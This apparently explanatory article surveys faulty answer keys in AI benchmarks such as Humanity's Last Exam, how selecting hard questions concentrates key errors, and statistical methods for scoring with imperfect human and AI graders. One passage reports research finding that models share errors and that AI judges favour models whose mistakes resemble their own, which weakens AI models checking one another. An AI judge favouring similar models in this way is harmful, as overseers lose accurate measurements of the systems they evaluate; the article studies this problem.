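Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 difficult questions in mathematics, the sciences, engineering and the humanities. Independent reviewers reported ambiguous questions and wrong answers in it. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) then checked the whole test in *HLE-Verified*. They work at Alibaba, and the models they scored include Alibaba's Qwen models.

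The items were checked in two stages. In the first, outside specialists judged each item's question, final answer and written solution separately, and several AI models attempted the question eight times to see whether they reached the recorded answer. In-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence and passed an item only if its question and answer both seemed sound. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts each proposed repairs to the faulty items. The in-house experts chose between the repairs or combined them, changing as little as possible and keeping what the question was meant to test.

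They passed 668 items unchanged, repaired 1,143 (46%) and classed 689 as uncertain. Many repairs changed only the written solution, which is not used in scoring, so the repair rate does not show that 46% of the answers in the key were wrong.

One of the wrong answers concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The question was what acceptance rate to expect if the same model was used as both draft and target. The recorded answer was "less than 1", because the question's author mistook slight numerical differences between hardware operations for a property of the method. But the rate is defined as the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and that ratio is exactly 1 for identical models.

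The problems differed by subject. Among the items that failed the first stage, 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of those in biology and medicine were wrong. In engineering and the humanities, the checkers found few definite errors but couldn't settle roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers. More effort may not resolve all the uncertain items, because some depend on unstated conventions or on points where experts disagree.

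Zhai and colleagues then compared models on the original and revised versions, using only the questions without images. The scores below are percentages. "Repaired questions" are those where the revision changed the question or the answer.

| Model | Whole test, original | Whole test, revised | Repaired questions, original | Repaired questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
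| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the repaired questions and 10 on the whole test, which implies that the repaired questions made up about a quarter of the test. The other models' figures give about the same share. A quarter is probably a better estimate than 46% of how much of the test was scored wrongly, though it leaves out any errors among the uncertain items.

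Repairing the questions did not change the models' ranking on the whole test, but it cut Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 from 7 points to 5. Someone choosing between the two on the original scores would have overestimated the difference. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first.

All the models in the comparison also did better on the repaired questions than on the revised test as a whole. Perhaps many of these questions had only looked hard because the key was wrong. The repairs may also have favoured answers that AI models tend to give, since models had helped with the checking. Alibaba's own model gained about as much as its rivals, so there is no sign that the repairs favoured it in particular.

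### Why selecting hard questions concentrates errors

People who write hard tests often try their questions on current models and keep the ones the models fail. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes a mild version of this. When 49 mathematicians compiled 100 research-level questions in spring 2026, they could submit a question only if at most three of five leading models answered it correctly.

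A model can miss a question because the question is hard or because the key is wrong, and a filter that keeps only the questions a model misses will keep both kinds. Suppose that authors write 1,000 questions and record a wrong answer for 50 of them, or 5%. If the model solves 70% of the 950 questions with correct answers recorded, it misses 285 of them. It is also marked wrong on the other 50, assuming that it never gives the same wrong answer as the key. The filtered test has 335 questions, of which 50, or about 15%, have wrong answers in the key.

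If a better model solves 90% of the valid questions, it misses only 95 of them. The authors then keep 145 questions, and the same 50 errors make up 34%. In general, if *e* is the share of wrong keys at the start and *s* is the share of valid questions that the model solves, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)).

| Valid questions the model solves | Questions kept out of 1,000 | Share of kept questions with wrong keys |
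|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 70% | 335 | 15% |
| 90% | 145 | 34% |
| 98% | 69 | 72% |

The authors make 50 errors in every row, but a better model removes more of the valid questions, so errors make up a larger share of those that remain. To keep that share constant under a stricter filter, authors have to make fewer errors.

The assumption that models never match a wrong key is a little too strong. On Humanity's Last Exam, models got credit for 8% to 20% of the faulty questions before anyone repaired them. If the model that solves 90% also matched 10 of the 50 wrong keys, 40 of the 135 questions kept would have wrong keys, or 30% instead of 34%.

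The errors in FrontierMath must have come mainly from writing and reviewing the problems, because this arithmetic can't explain them. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark, the best models solved less than 2% of it, so a filter of this kind would have removed almost nothing and left the share of errors nearly unchanged.

The same calculation applies to the problems still unsolved after a test has been in use for a while. If 42% of the keys are wrong and models solve 90% of the valid problems, nearly nine in ten of the unsolved problems have wrong keys. Anyone who studies the unsolved problems to learn what AI still can't do will mostly be studying errors in the answer key.

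### Errors that anyone could have found

Checking an answer key doesn't always require rare expertise. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine benchmarks in which a model must apply written rules to a case, such as tax rules to a family's income. The question usually includes the rules, so an ordinary careful reader can often check the answer.

In RuleArena Tax, one of these benchmarks, the tax form has a line where the taxpayer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is zero or less. The program that produced the answer key did not replace negative results with zero. In one case it carried −$1,090 forward and calculated a refund of $387, but the taxpayer owed $703 under the form's rule. Adding the missing rule changed 27 of the 300 answers.

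Xiao and Cai rescored three models' existing responses. GPT6 Luna rose from 241 accepted answers to 261, Haiku 5.5 from 209 to 224 and Gemma 4 31B from 195 to 220. The ranking stayed the same, but Haiku's lead over Gemma fell from 14 answers to 4 because Gemma had more often been marked wrong for following the rule. Across the three models, rescoring changed 61 answers from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. That one had originally been accepted because its errors happened to cancel out and match the faulty key.

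A correct key doesn't help if the scoring software is faulty. In LegalBench's numerical tax task, the software deleted decimal points, so it read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million and rejected it. It also rejected every correct answer of zero. Repairing both faults raised the three models' scores from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and changed their ranking.

Wrong reference answers can also make a model perform worse. In OpenExempt, a benchmark about which property people can protect from their creditors, later questions present the reference answers to earlier steps as facts. Xiao and Cai adapted 69 of these cases. Haiku got 50 right when given the published amounts, 68 with amounts Xiao and Cai had recalculated, and 69 with no amounts. Recalculating the amounts barely changed the other two models' scores, so the effect depends on how much a model relies on the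 amounts it is given.

The audit gives no overall error rate. Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks that were open to inspection, read selected cases with the help of AI and had no legal or tax experts. The audit does show that an error can survive because no one has read carefully, even when checking it takes little skill. Rerunning the benchmark's own program wouldn't have revealed the OpenExempt errors, because the program reproduces them exactly.

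### Using AI to check the key

Checking 350 research problems by hand would take experts hundreds or thousands of hours. An AI model can attempt all of them, compare its answers with the key and flag the ones that differ for people to review. As models approach the level of the people who wrote the questions, their disagreements with the key become more informative.

The Leipzig mathematicians used AI in this way after collecting their questions. An AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical problems. As a result, the contributors revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and 3 others were removed. During later test runs, the contributors corrected four more answers. Three of the corrected answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's. In the fourth case, the key and the model were both wrong, so the model's answer was useful as a warning but not as a replacement for the answer in the key.

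Ordinary testing also reveals such errors. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that evaluating GPT-5.2 models exposed faults in two problems, and that several models then received credit they had been denied.

A model's confidence may help reviewers decide which answers in the key to check first. Zhai and colleagues compared each model's stated confidence with how often its answers matched the key. On the repaired questions, changing the key reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the mismatch between the two, from 63 to 28, meaning that much of its apparent overconfidence had come from the key. A confident answer that contradicts the key is therefore worth checking, although models are also confidently wrong about many questions whose keys are correct.

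People still have to judge what the AI finds. Epoch AI expected some of the flags to be false alarms, and Xiao and Cai rejected one proposed change to an answer after reading the source. The first round of flags also missed some errors in FrontierMath, where the count rose from about a third to 42%.

The main weakness of this method is that it directs attention to questions where the model and the key disagree. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions with 50 wrong keys, the model might give the same wrong answer as the key on 10 of them, perhaps because it and the question's author relied on the same mistaken paper. A reviewer who looks only at disagreements can then find at most 40 errors, and the model keeps getting points for the other 10. Correcting all 40 removes every error that lowered the model's score and leaves only errors that raise it, so a score that was too low becomes slightly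 too high.

The chance that a model's wrong answer matches a wrong key depends on the form of the answer. Two people who make different mistakes in a FrontierMath problem will rarely reach the same large number, so a shared wrong answer usually comes from the same wrong argument. But on a yes-or-no question, any model that gets the answer wrong will match a wrong key. The Leipzig organisers found that even research mathematicians sometimes struggled to write questions whose answers nobody could guess.

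A reference program can contain a mistake and still give the right answer. Xiao and Cai found one for a tax case that counted a dependent's allowance twice and left out the taxpayer's own. Both allowances were worth $2,000, so the total was correct and the program passed its test, but it would give wrong answers for families of a different size.

To find errors shared by the model and the key, reviewers also have to examine a random sample of the questions on which the two agree. Few will want to, because each question may take an expert several hours and most will turn out to be fine. Zhai and colleagues did something close to this by requiring experts to approve each of the 668 items that passed unchanged. The Leipzig AI review also covered every question, but an AI that accepts the same false theorem as a question's author may miss the error.

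Some checks of an answer key need neither an expert nor a model's opinion. Xiao and Cai searched PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether a recorded series of actions breaks a policy, for identical questions with different answers in the key. In one set of 11,545 test items, they found 60 groups of such questions. Any system that always answers the same question the same way must disagree with at least 61 of the key's answers. The check doesn't reveal which answers are wrong, and it misses any error that the benchmark's creators made consistently.

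### Treating the key as a revisable record

Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* proposes treating an answer key as unfinished even after experts have filled it in. To test AI systems that check the claims in long research reports, researchers at the company asked specialists with doctoral-level training to verify claims in their own fields. The researchers included some claims whose answers they already knew, and the specialists got only 60.8% of these right.

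The researchers then tried a procedure called "audit-then-score". When the AI checker disagrees with the key, it has to submit evidence and a written argument. An auditor, who can be a human expert, compares this with the reasons recorded for the existing answer and changes the key if the challenge is stronger. The AI gets its score only after the auditor has decided. After four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims had risen to 90.9%. The specialists evidently found it much easier to compare two worked-out arguments than to work out an answer from scratch.

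The hidden claims make this result convincing, because a key that had only moved towards the AI's opinions wouldn't have become more accurate on those claims. Without such a control, a company whose system files most of the challenges could correct the errors that hurt its own score and would have no reason to report those that help it. Inviting challenges from competing systems would reduce this risk, except for errors that all the systems share.

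Scores from before and after a key is revised also can't be compared directly. This applies to GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old Tier 4 and Claude Fable 5's 88% on the new one. Evaluators therefore need to publish a version number with each score and keep the models' original responses so that they can mark them again with the revised key.

Xiao and Cai sort their corrections by what an evaluator has to do next. If only the key or the scoring program was wrong, as with the omitted tax rule, the evaluator can mark the old responses again. If the question itself lacked a necessary rule, adding it creates a new question, so the models have to answer again. If nobody can establish the right answer, the evaluator can leave the question out but has to report how many questions the score covered before and after, since removing questions a model failed could make it appear to improve.

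A dated record also helps with a different fault, keys that were right when written but have since become outdated. Epoch AI has begun testing models on open problems, whose solutions a computer can check without a key (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*).

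## Measuring accuracy with imperfect graders

Reviewing an answer key removes some errors but rarely all, and for many tasks a review is too expensive. An evaluator who knows roughly how often the reference answers are wrong can still estimate how much the errors distort a score, and sometimes correct for it.

### How errors in the reference change a score

Suppose a task has yes-or-no answers. A system is right with probability *a* and the reference is right with probability *r*. If their errors are independent, the two agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give:

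score = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

A system that is right 95% of the time, scored against a reference that is right 90% of the time, gets 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86. A system that copies all the experts' errors is right only 90% of the time but scores 100%.

An evaluator who knows *r* can run the formula backwards:

*a* = (score − (1 − *r*)) / (2*r* − 1) = (0.86 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.95

This correction works only if the system's errors are independent of the reference's. If the system errs only on cases where the reference is also wrong, it scores 95%, and the correction gives an impossible accuracy of 106%. The evaluator can at least tell from this that an assumption is false. A score of 89% would give a corrected accuracy of 99%, which looks plausible even if it is wrong.

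In medicine, one accuracy figure hides too much, so doctors use two. Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 people have a disease. An AI system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%, while the reference has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. If their errors are independent, the numbers come out like this:

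| | Reference says ill | Reference says healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Truly ill | 800 | 200 |
| Truly healthy | 180 | 8,820 |
| Total | 980 | 9,020 |
| Flagged by the system | 760 + 9 = 769 | 190 + 441 = 631 |

The system flags 769 of the 980 people whom the reference labels as ill, so its sensitivity appears to be about 78% instead of 95%. Its specificity appears to be 93%. The sensitivity looks low because the reference labels 180 healthy people as ill. The system correctly clears 171 of them, but each one counts as a missed case.

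The distortion grows as the disease gets rarer, because a larger share of the reference's positives are false. If only 1% of the people were ill, the same system and the same reference would give an apparent sensitivity of 31%. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) describes a real cattle farm in England where about 1% of the herd had tuberculosis. A blood test with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 96.5% would have been right about only one in five of the animals it flagged. Anyone who used it as a reference would be measuring a new test's sensitivity mostly on healthy animals.

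*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) derives formulas that undo this distortion, again assuming independent errors. In one example with 110 patients, a new test has an apparent sensitivity of 76% and an apparent specificity of 80%. If the reference has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the corrected figures are 91% and 86%. If the reference's figures are 75% and 90%, the corrected figures are 85% and 100%. The correction therefore depends heavily on how well the evaluator knows the reference's error rates, which usually come from a separate study of different patients.

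### Learning from disagreement

Often nobody knows the reference's error rates. Walter and Irwig point out that assuming one grader, such as a senior clinician, makes no errors biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) gave a way to estimate every grader's error rate at once without knowing any of the correct answers.

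Their method alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each grader's accuracy. Suppose graders A, B and C each mark the same 10 pieces of work as acceptable or not. All three agree on five pieces. C alone dissents on three, B alone on one and A alone on one. If the majority verdict is initially treated as correct, A and B are each right on nine pieces and C on seven.

The next step uses these accuracies to work out how likely the majority is to be right on each piece. When C alone dissents, either A and B are right and C is wrong (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.243) or the reverse is true (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007). The majority is therefore right with probability 0.243 / 0.250, or 97%. The other patterns work the same way:

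| Pattern | Pieces of work | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 5 | 99.5% |
| C alone dissents | 3 | 97% |
| B alone dissents | 1 | 70% |
| A alone dissents | 1 | 70% |

The method then recalculates the graders' accuracies, using these probabilities instead of a simple majority. C gets almost full credit for the five unanimous pieces, almost none for the three dissents, and 0.7 for each of the other two, for a total of about 6.5 out of 10. A and B each get 8.9. Repeating the two steps until the numbers stop changing gives accuracies of 89% for A and B and 63% for C.

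This example assumes that both answers are equally common and that each grader's accuracy is the same whichever answer is correct. The full method also estimates how common each answer is and gives each grader a separate error rate for each correct answer.

It may seem strange that disagreements alone can reveal who is right. But if two graders with accuracies *a* and *b* err independently, the formula for their agreement rearranges to

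2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a* − 1)(2*b* − 1).

Three graders form three pairs, which give three such equations for the three unknown accuracies. A and B agree on 8 pieces out of 10, and each agrees with C on 6. The equations have two solutions, which are accuracies of 89%, 89% and 63% for A, B and C, or their complements, 11%, 11% and 37%. The user has to rule out the second solution by assuming that the graders do better than chance.

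Unlike a majority vote, the method can select the minority's answer. If one grader is right 95% of the time and two others are each right 70% of the time, the first has a 78% chance of being right when the other two both disagree with the first.

### Two tests and two populations

Two graders form only one pair, which gives too little information to estimate their error rates. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests*, solved this problem for doctors comparing a new test with a standard test whose error rates they don't know.

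Giving both tests to one population produces four possible results: both positive, only the first positive, only the second positive, or both negative. The four proportions add up to 1, so only three are independent. But there are five unknowns, the prevalence of the disease and the sensitivity and specificity of each test, so many combinations of values would fit the data perfectly.

A second population supplies three more quantities but adds only one unknown, its own prevalence, as long as each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations. That makes six quantities and six unknowns. The prevalences have to differ, since otherwise the second population would produce the same three proportions. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly when the two prevalences are similar.

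A third test can replace the second population. Three tests have eight possible patterns of results, which supply seven independent quantities, the same as the number of unknowns. For *R* tests, according to *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland*, the number of populations must be at least *R* / (2^(*R* − 1) − 1).

Estimates can be imprecise even when there are enough equations to solve for them. In planning a trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* calculated that 50,000 samples would measure a sensitivity of 70% only to within about 5 percentage points.

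The assumption that a test performs equally well in both populations can also fail. A screening service might compare an AI reader with a human reader in two regions with different rates of breast cancer. If the regions also use different mammography machines, the AI's sensitivity could differ between them, and the calculation would attribute that difference to something else.

### When graders share errors

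Both methods treat agreement as evidence of accuracy, which makes sense only if graders make their mistakes independently. In the example of 10 pieces of work, C might have been right every time. A and B might have shared a mistaken rule that made them both wrong on the three pieces where C disagreed with them, and each might have made one further mistake alone. A and B would then each be right on only 6 of the 10 pieces. Because the verdicts are the same, the calculation would still give A and B 89% and C 63%. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind would make these wrong estimates look more certain.

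*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an example in which a new test detects 80% of ill people, while the reference test detects 50% and never flags a healthy person. If the tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, its measured sensitivity rises to 96%.

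Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to the calculation, but each term is another unknown. Two tests in two populations give six quantities, just enough to estimate the six unknowns already there. Lewis and Torgerson say that estimating more requires additional tests or populations, or justified outside knowledge about some of the values. They consider it reasonable to assume independent errors only for tests with different biological foundations, such as examining a carcass and looking for the germ's DNA.

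AI models learn from much of the same text, and companies train them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

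Faulty answer keys may account for part of this. If two models correctly answer a question whose key is wrong, the comparison counts it as a shared error, which would happen more often with accurate models. But wrong keys wouldn't explain why models from the same company shared more errors than equally accurate models from different companies.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after a correction for chance agreement like the one in Cohen's kappa. This weakens the case for expecting models to check one another better as they improve, although models that make few mistakes also share few in absolute terms.

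Putting several models on a panel therefore helps less than it seems it should. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference was the majority view of 100 people. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

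*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time by majority vote, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time by majority vote. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by the Dawid–Skene method or by known accuracy closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be defensible readings that fewer people chose. The result was similar on two other sets of sentences and on a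 test of preferences between pairs of answers.

### AI judges

The simplest way to use an AI judge is to treat its own answers as the reference. Kim and colleagues found that judges used this way overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they marked a right answer wrong whenever their own answer was wrong.

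An imperfect judge can rank a worse system above a better one. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. System X gets those 80 right and 10 more, and system Y gets the 80 right and 15 more. X's answers match the judge's on the 80 and on the 10 that both get wrong, so X scores 90. Y's answers match on the 80 and on only 5 others, so Y scores 85 despite being more accurate. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every system gets right everything that the judge gets right.

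Using a judge from a different company doesn't solve the problem. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the free-text answers of 39 models without an answer key, and compared the marks with the models' scores on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, all nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other companies. The researchers point out that this correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher marks.

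AI judges also have biases unrelated to their knowledge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared eight judges on picking the better of two answers. The weakest changed its verdict in 32% of cases when the answers swapped places, and one of the strongest did so in 15%.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) shows most clearly how much a judge depends on the answer key. The study concerns perovskites, a class of crystals used in solar cells. Han, Zhou and Yuan wrote 755 questions, such as what the median performance of a certain type of cell is, and computed the answers from a database of 45,441 experimental records. Six AI set-ups, all built on the model Qwen3-14B, gave 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Three judges then marked every answer under three conditions: with the answer key,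 with the passages and database results that the set-up had retrieved, and with only the question and the answer.

| Judge | What it saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |
| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| | Question and answer | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Answer key | 10.3% | 16.6% | 25.2% |
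| | Retrieved material | 30.1% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| | Question and answer | 45.7% | 41.1% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% | 32.5% |
| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% | 31.7% |
| | Question and answer | 58.0% | 22.4% | 62.1% |

Claude's kappa with the truth was 0.98 when it had the answer key and mostly just had to compare two answers, but fell to 0.56 without the key. The retrieved material raised this only to 0.58, since eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. A judge that could query the full database might do much better, so the result applies mainly to questions that a judge lacks the data to check.

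With the retrieved material, Claude reported an accuracy of 20.8%, which was almost exactly right only because its errors cancelled out. It rejected a third of the right answers, which were few, and accepted a small share of the wrong answers, which were many. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for the accuracy at which such errors cancel. A judge that accepts a share *f* of wrong answers and rejects a share *g* of right ones overstates accuracies below *f* / (*f* + *g*) and understates those above it. With Claude's error rates, this point is 21%, very close to the true accuracy. A judge with the same error rates would report 44% for a system that was right 60% of the time.

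A judge's error rates also vary with the system it grades. Without the answer key or the retrieved material, Claude accepted 47% of the wrong answers from the set-up that queried a database, but only 6% to 11% of those from set-ups that searched text. The two Qwen judges, given only the questions and answers, ranked the set-up that answered from memory first, although it was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-14B produced all the answers and was also one of the judges, so it was grading mistakes that it might well make itself.

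A judge may be weakest on the problems that are hardest for the system it judges. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) introduced an error into good AI responses, for example by swapping a cause and its effect. A small model then tried to repair each response, once with feedback about the error and once without. The researchers kept the cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the error, so a judge should always have preferred that version.

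The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly in 87.7% of the cases where it could fix the error unaided, but in 72.2% of those where it needed feedback to fix it. The difficulty of the errors could explain both why it needed feedback and why it chose wrongly more often. Another AI model decided which repairs had worked, although it usually agreed with human annotators on these artificial errors. Whatever the cause of the gap, an evaluator who measures a judge's accuracy on easy cases will probably overestimate its accuracy on hard ones.

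*Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators* (de Wynter, 2025) proposes a way to test judges without reference answers. For each case, the judge must produce a similar case and pass a randomly chosen check that the two match on written criteria. De Wynter proves that a judge that can't determine the correct labels passes three rounds less than 2% of the time. The proof assumes that the correct label follows from the criteria and a fixed rule for combining them. That assumption may hold for tax rules, but it doesn't hold for a radiologist's judgment, much of which nobody has managed to write down.

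### Correcting many AI grades with a few trusted ones

If an evaluator can get some trusted grades, there is a way to use a biased judge without knowing why it is biased. The method, called prediction-powered inference, has the AI judge grade a large number of answers and an expert grade a small random sample, which the judge grades as well. The sample shows how far the judge's average is off, and the evaluator subtracts the difference:

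estimate = judge's average on the many + average of (trusted grade − judge's grade) on the few

For example, suppose an AI judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. An expert and the judge then both grade another 200, of which the expert passes 70% and the judge 78%. The judge's pass rate was 8 points too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the 10,000 answers is 80 − 8 = 72%.

Unlike the Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter methods, this method doesn't require independent errors. If the judge shares the system's mistakes, it will also be too generous on the sample, so the correction will be larger. But the method assumes the trusted grades are correct. If the expert is wrong about 10% of the cases, the estimate converges on the score the expert would have given, including any distortion from those errors.

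The judge's grades reduce the margin of error. With the expert's 200 grades alone, it is about 6.4 percentage points either way. If the judge passed 24 answers that the expert failed, and failed 8 that the expert passed, adding the judge's grades reduces the margin to 5.5 points. Dorner and colleagues describe a refinement that gives the judge's grades more or less weight depending on how closely they track the expert's. This reduces the margin to 5.1 points, so the judge's 10,000 grades help about as much as 110 more grades from the expert would.

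### At most twice the trusted grades

Dorner and colleagues prove that the gain has a ceiling. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's grades and the trusted ones, then even with unlimited AI grades, each trusted grade is worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary ones. They then show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the system it judges. The ceiling is then 2. An evaluator who would need 1,000 trusted grades without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

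This is because a good system makes few errors, and a judge less accurate than the system makes more errors than the system does. Suppose a system gets 950 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge correctly grades 90% of both the right and the wrong answers. The judge flags 45 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 95 right ones. About two thirds of its flags are mistakes, and only trusted grades can show which. With this judge, each trusted grade is worth about 1.3 trusted grades without it, well below the ceiling.

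The theorem assumes that trusted grades mark answers as either right or wrong, and that the answers given trusted grades are a random sample. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average whatever the judge's error rates, and that the evaluator doesn't model which kinds of question the judge gets wrong. Finally, the judge has to agree with the trusted grades at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right. The main theorem covers judges that give yes-or-no verdicts. For judges that give probabilities, Dorner and colleagues prove the same ceiling for prediction-powered inference under a similar condition.

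In their experiments with 2024 models, the gain stayed below 2 in nearly every comparison and was often much smaller. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B. The theorem doesn't depend on the models' age. The systems that evaluators most want to test improve along with the judges, and a newly released model is often better than any available judge.

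An evaluator could use fewer trusted grades by accepting a possibly biased estimate, for instance by measuring the judge's error rates on one system and assuming that they hold for the next. That assumption can be badly wrong. In the perovskite results, the same judge accepted under 11% of one set-up's errors and 47% of another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that comparing two models is more fragile than scoring one, because a correction may not suit both equally well. An evaluator who wants to rank five systems therefore needs trusted grades for answers from all five.

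This need remains even when a judge and experts agree closely. Dorner and colleagues show that the raw scores from a judge that agrees with the trusted grades 99% of the time can still put two systems in the wrong order when they are up to 2 points apart, as leading models often are.

The ceiling rises if judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, each trusted grade can be worth up to 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, up to 20. Judging can be easier for code, which a judge can run, or when there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Choosing which answers the expert grades, instead of sampling them with equal probability, may also help, although Dorner and colleagues found that one such scheme rarely gained more than a factor of two on the best models.

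## Tests that need no answer key

Correcting an AI judge's grades requires at least a few trusted grades, which nobody can supply for the hardest tasks. An evaluator can still ask for answers that a computer can check, look for contradictions between answers, ask about events that haven't happened yet, or plant a fault and see whether an audit finds it.

### Answers that are easy to check

Finding two whole numbers larger than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work. But anyone given 83 and 97 can check them with one multiplication, so an evaluator who sets this problem doesn't need to know the answer.

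Most research mathematics requires a proof of a general claim, and a proof is much harder to check than a multiplication. The project First Proof (2026) gave ten research problems to five AI systems, and thirty expert reviewers met for two days to grade the solutions.

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, lets a computer do this checking. A person or an AI writes the claim and its proof in Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps and a few axioms. If the proof passes, the claim as written in Lean is true, barring a bug in Lean. If it fails, the claim may still be true, because the proof may contain only a small mistake.

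In October 2026, Lean proofs confirmed a result that contradicted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once. Each condition names values for up to three variables and holds if at least one of them has its named value. With *n* variables, there are 2^*n* combinations of values to try.

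*The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, explains that Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced the exponential time hypothesis in 1999. The hypothesis states that for some constant *c* greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time 2^(*cn*), so doubling the number of variables squares the time. Researchers derived many other results about hard problems from this assumption. An answer key written in September 2026 would probably have given the wrong answer on whether the hypothesis is true.

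An OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time is roughly 2 to the power of *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found its own refutation on 16 October without human input. Both companies supplied Lean proofs.

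### Whether the formal claim is the intended one

The kernel can't check whether the claim written in Lean is the one people care about. If someone had written the refutation in Lean but forgotten to limit the algorithm's running time, the claim would be trivially true, because trying all 2^*n* combinations of truth values also solves 3-SAT.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider checked OpenAI's Lean claim for this kind of fault. He found that it states the intended result correctly, but with a weaker limit on the running time than the paper gives. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but the Lean proof doesn't confirm the paper's exact limit. Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large, so the algorithm won't solve any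 real 3-SAT problem faster.

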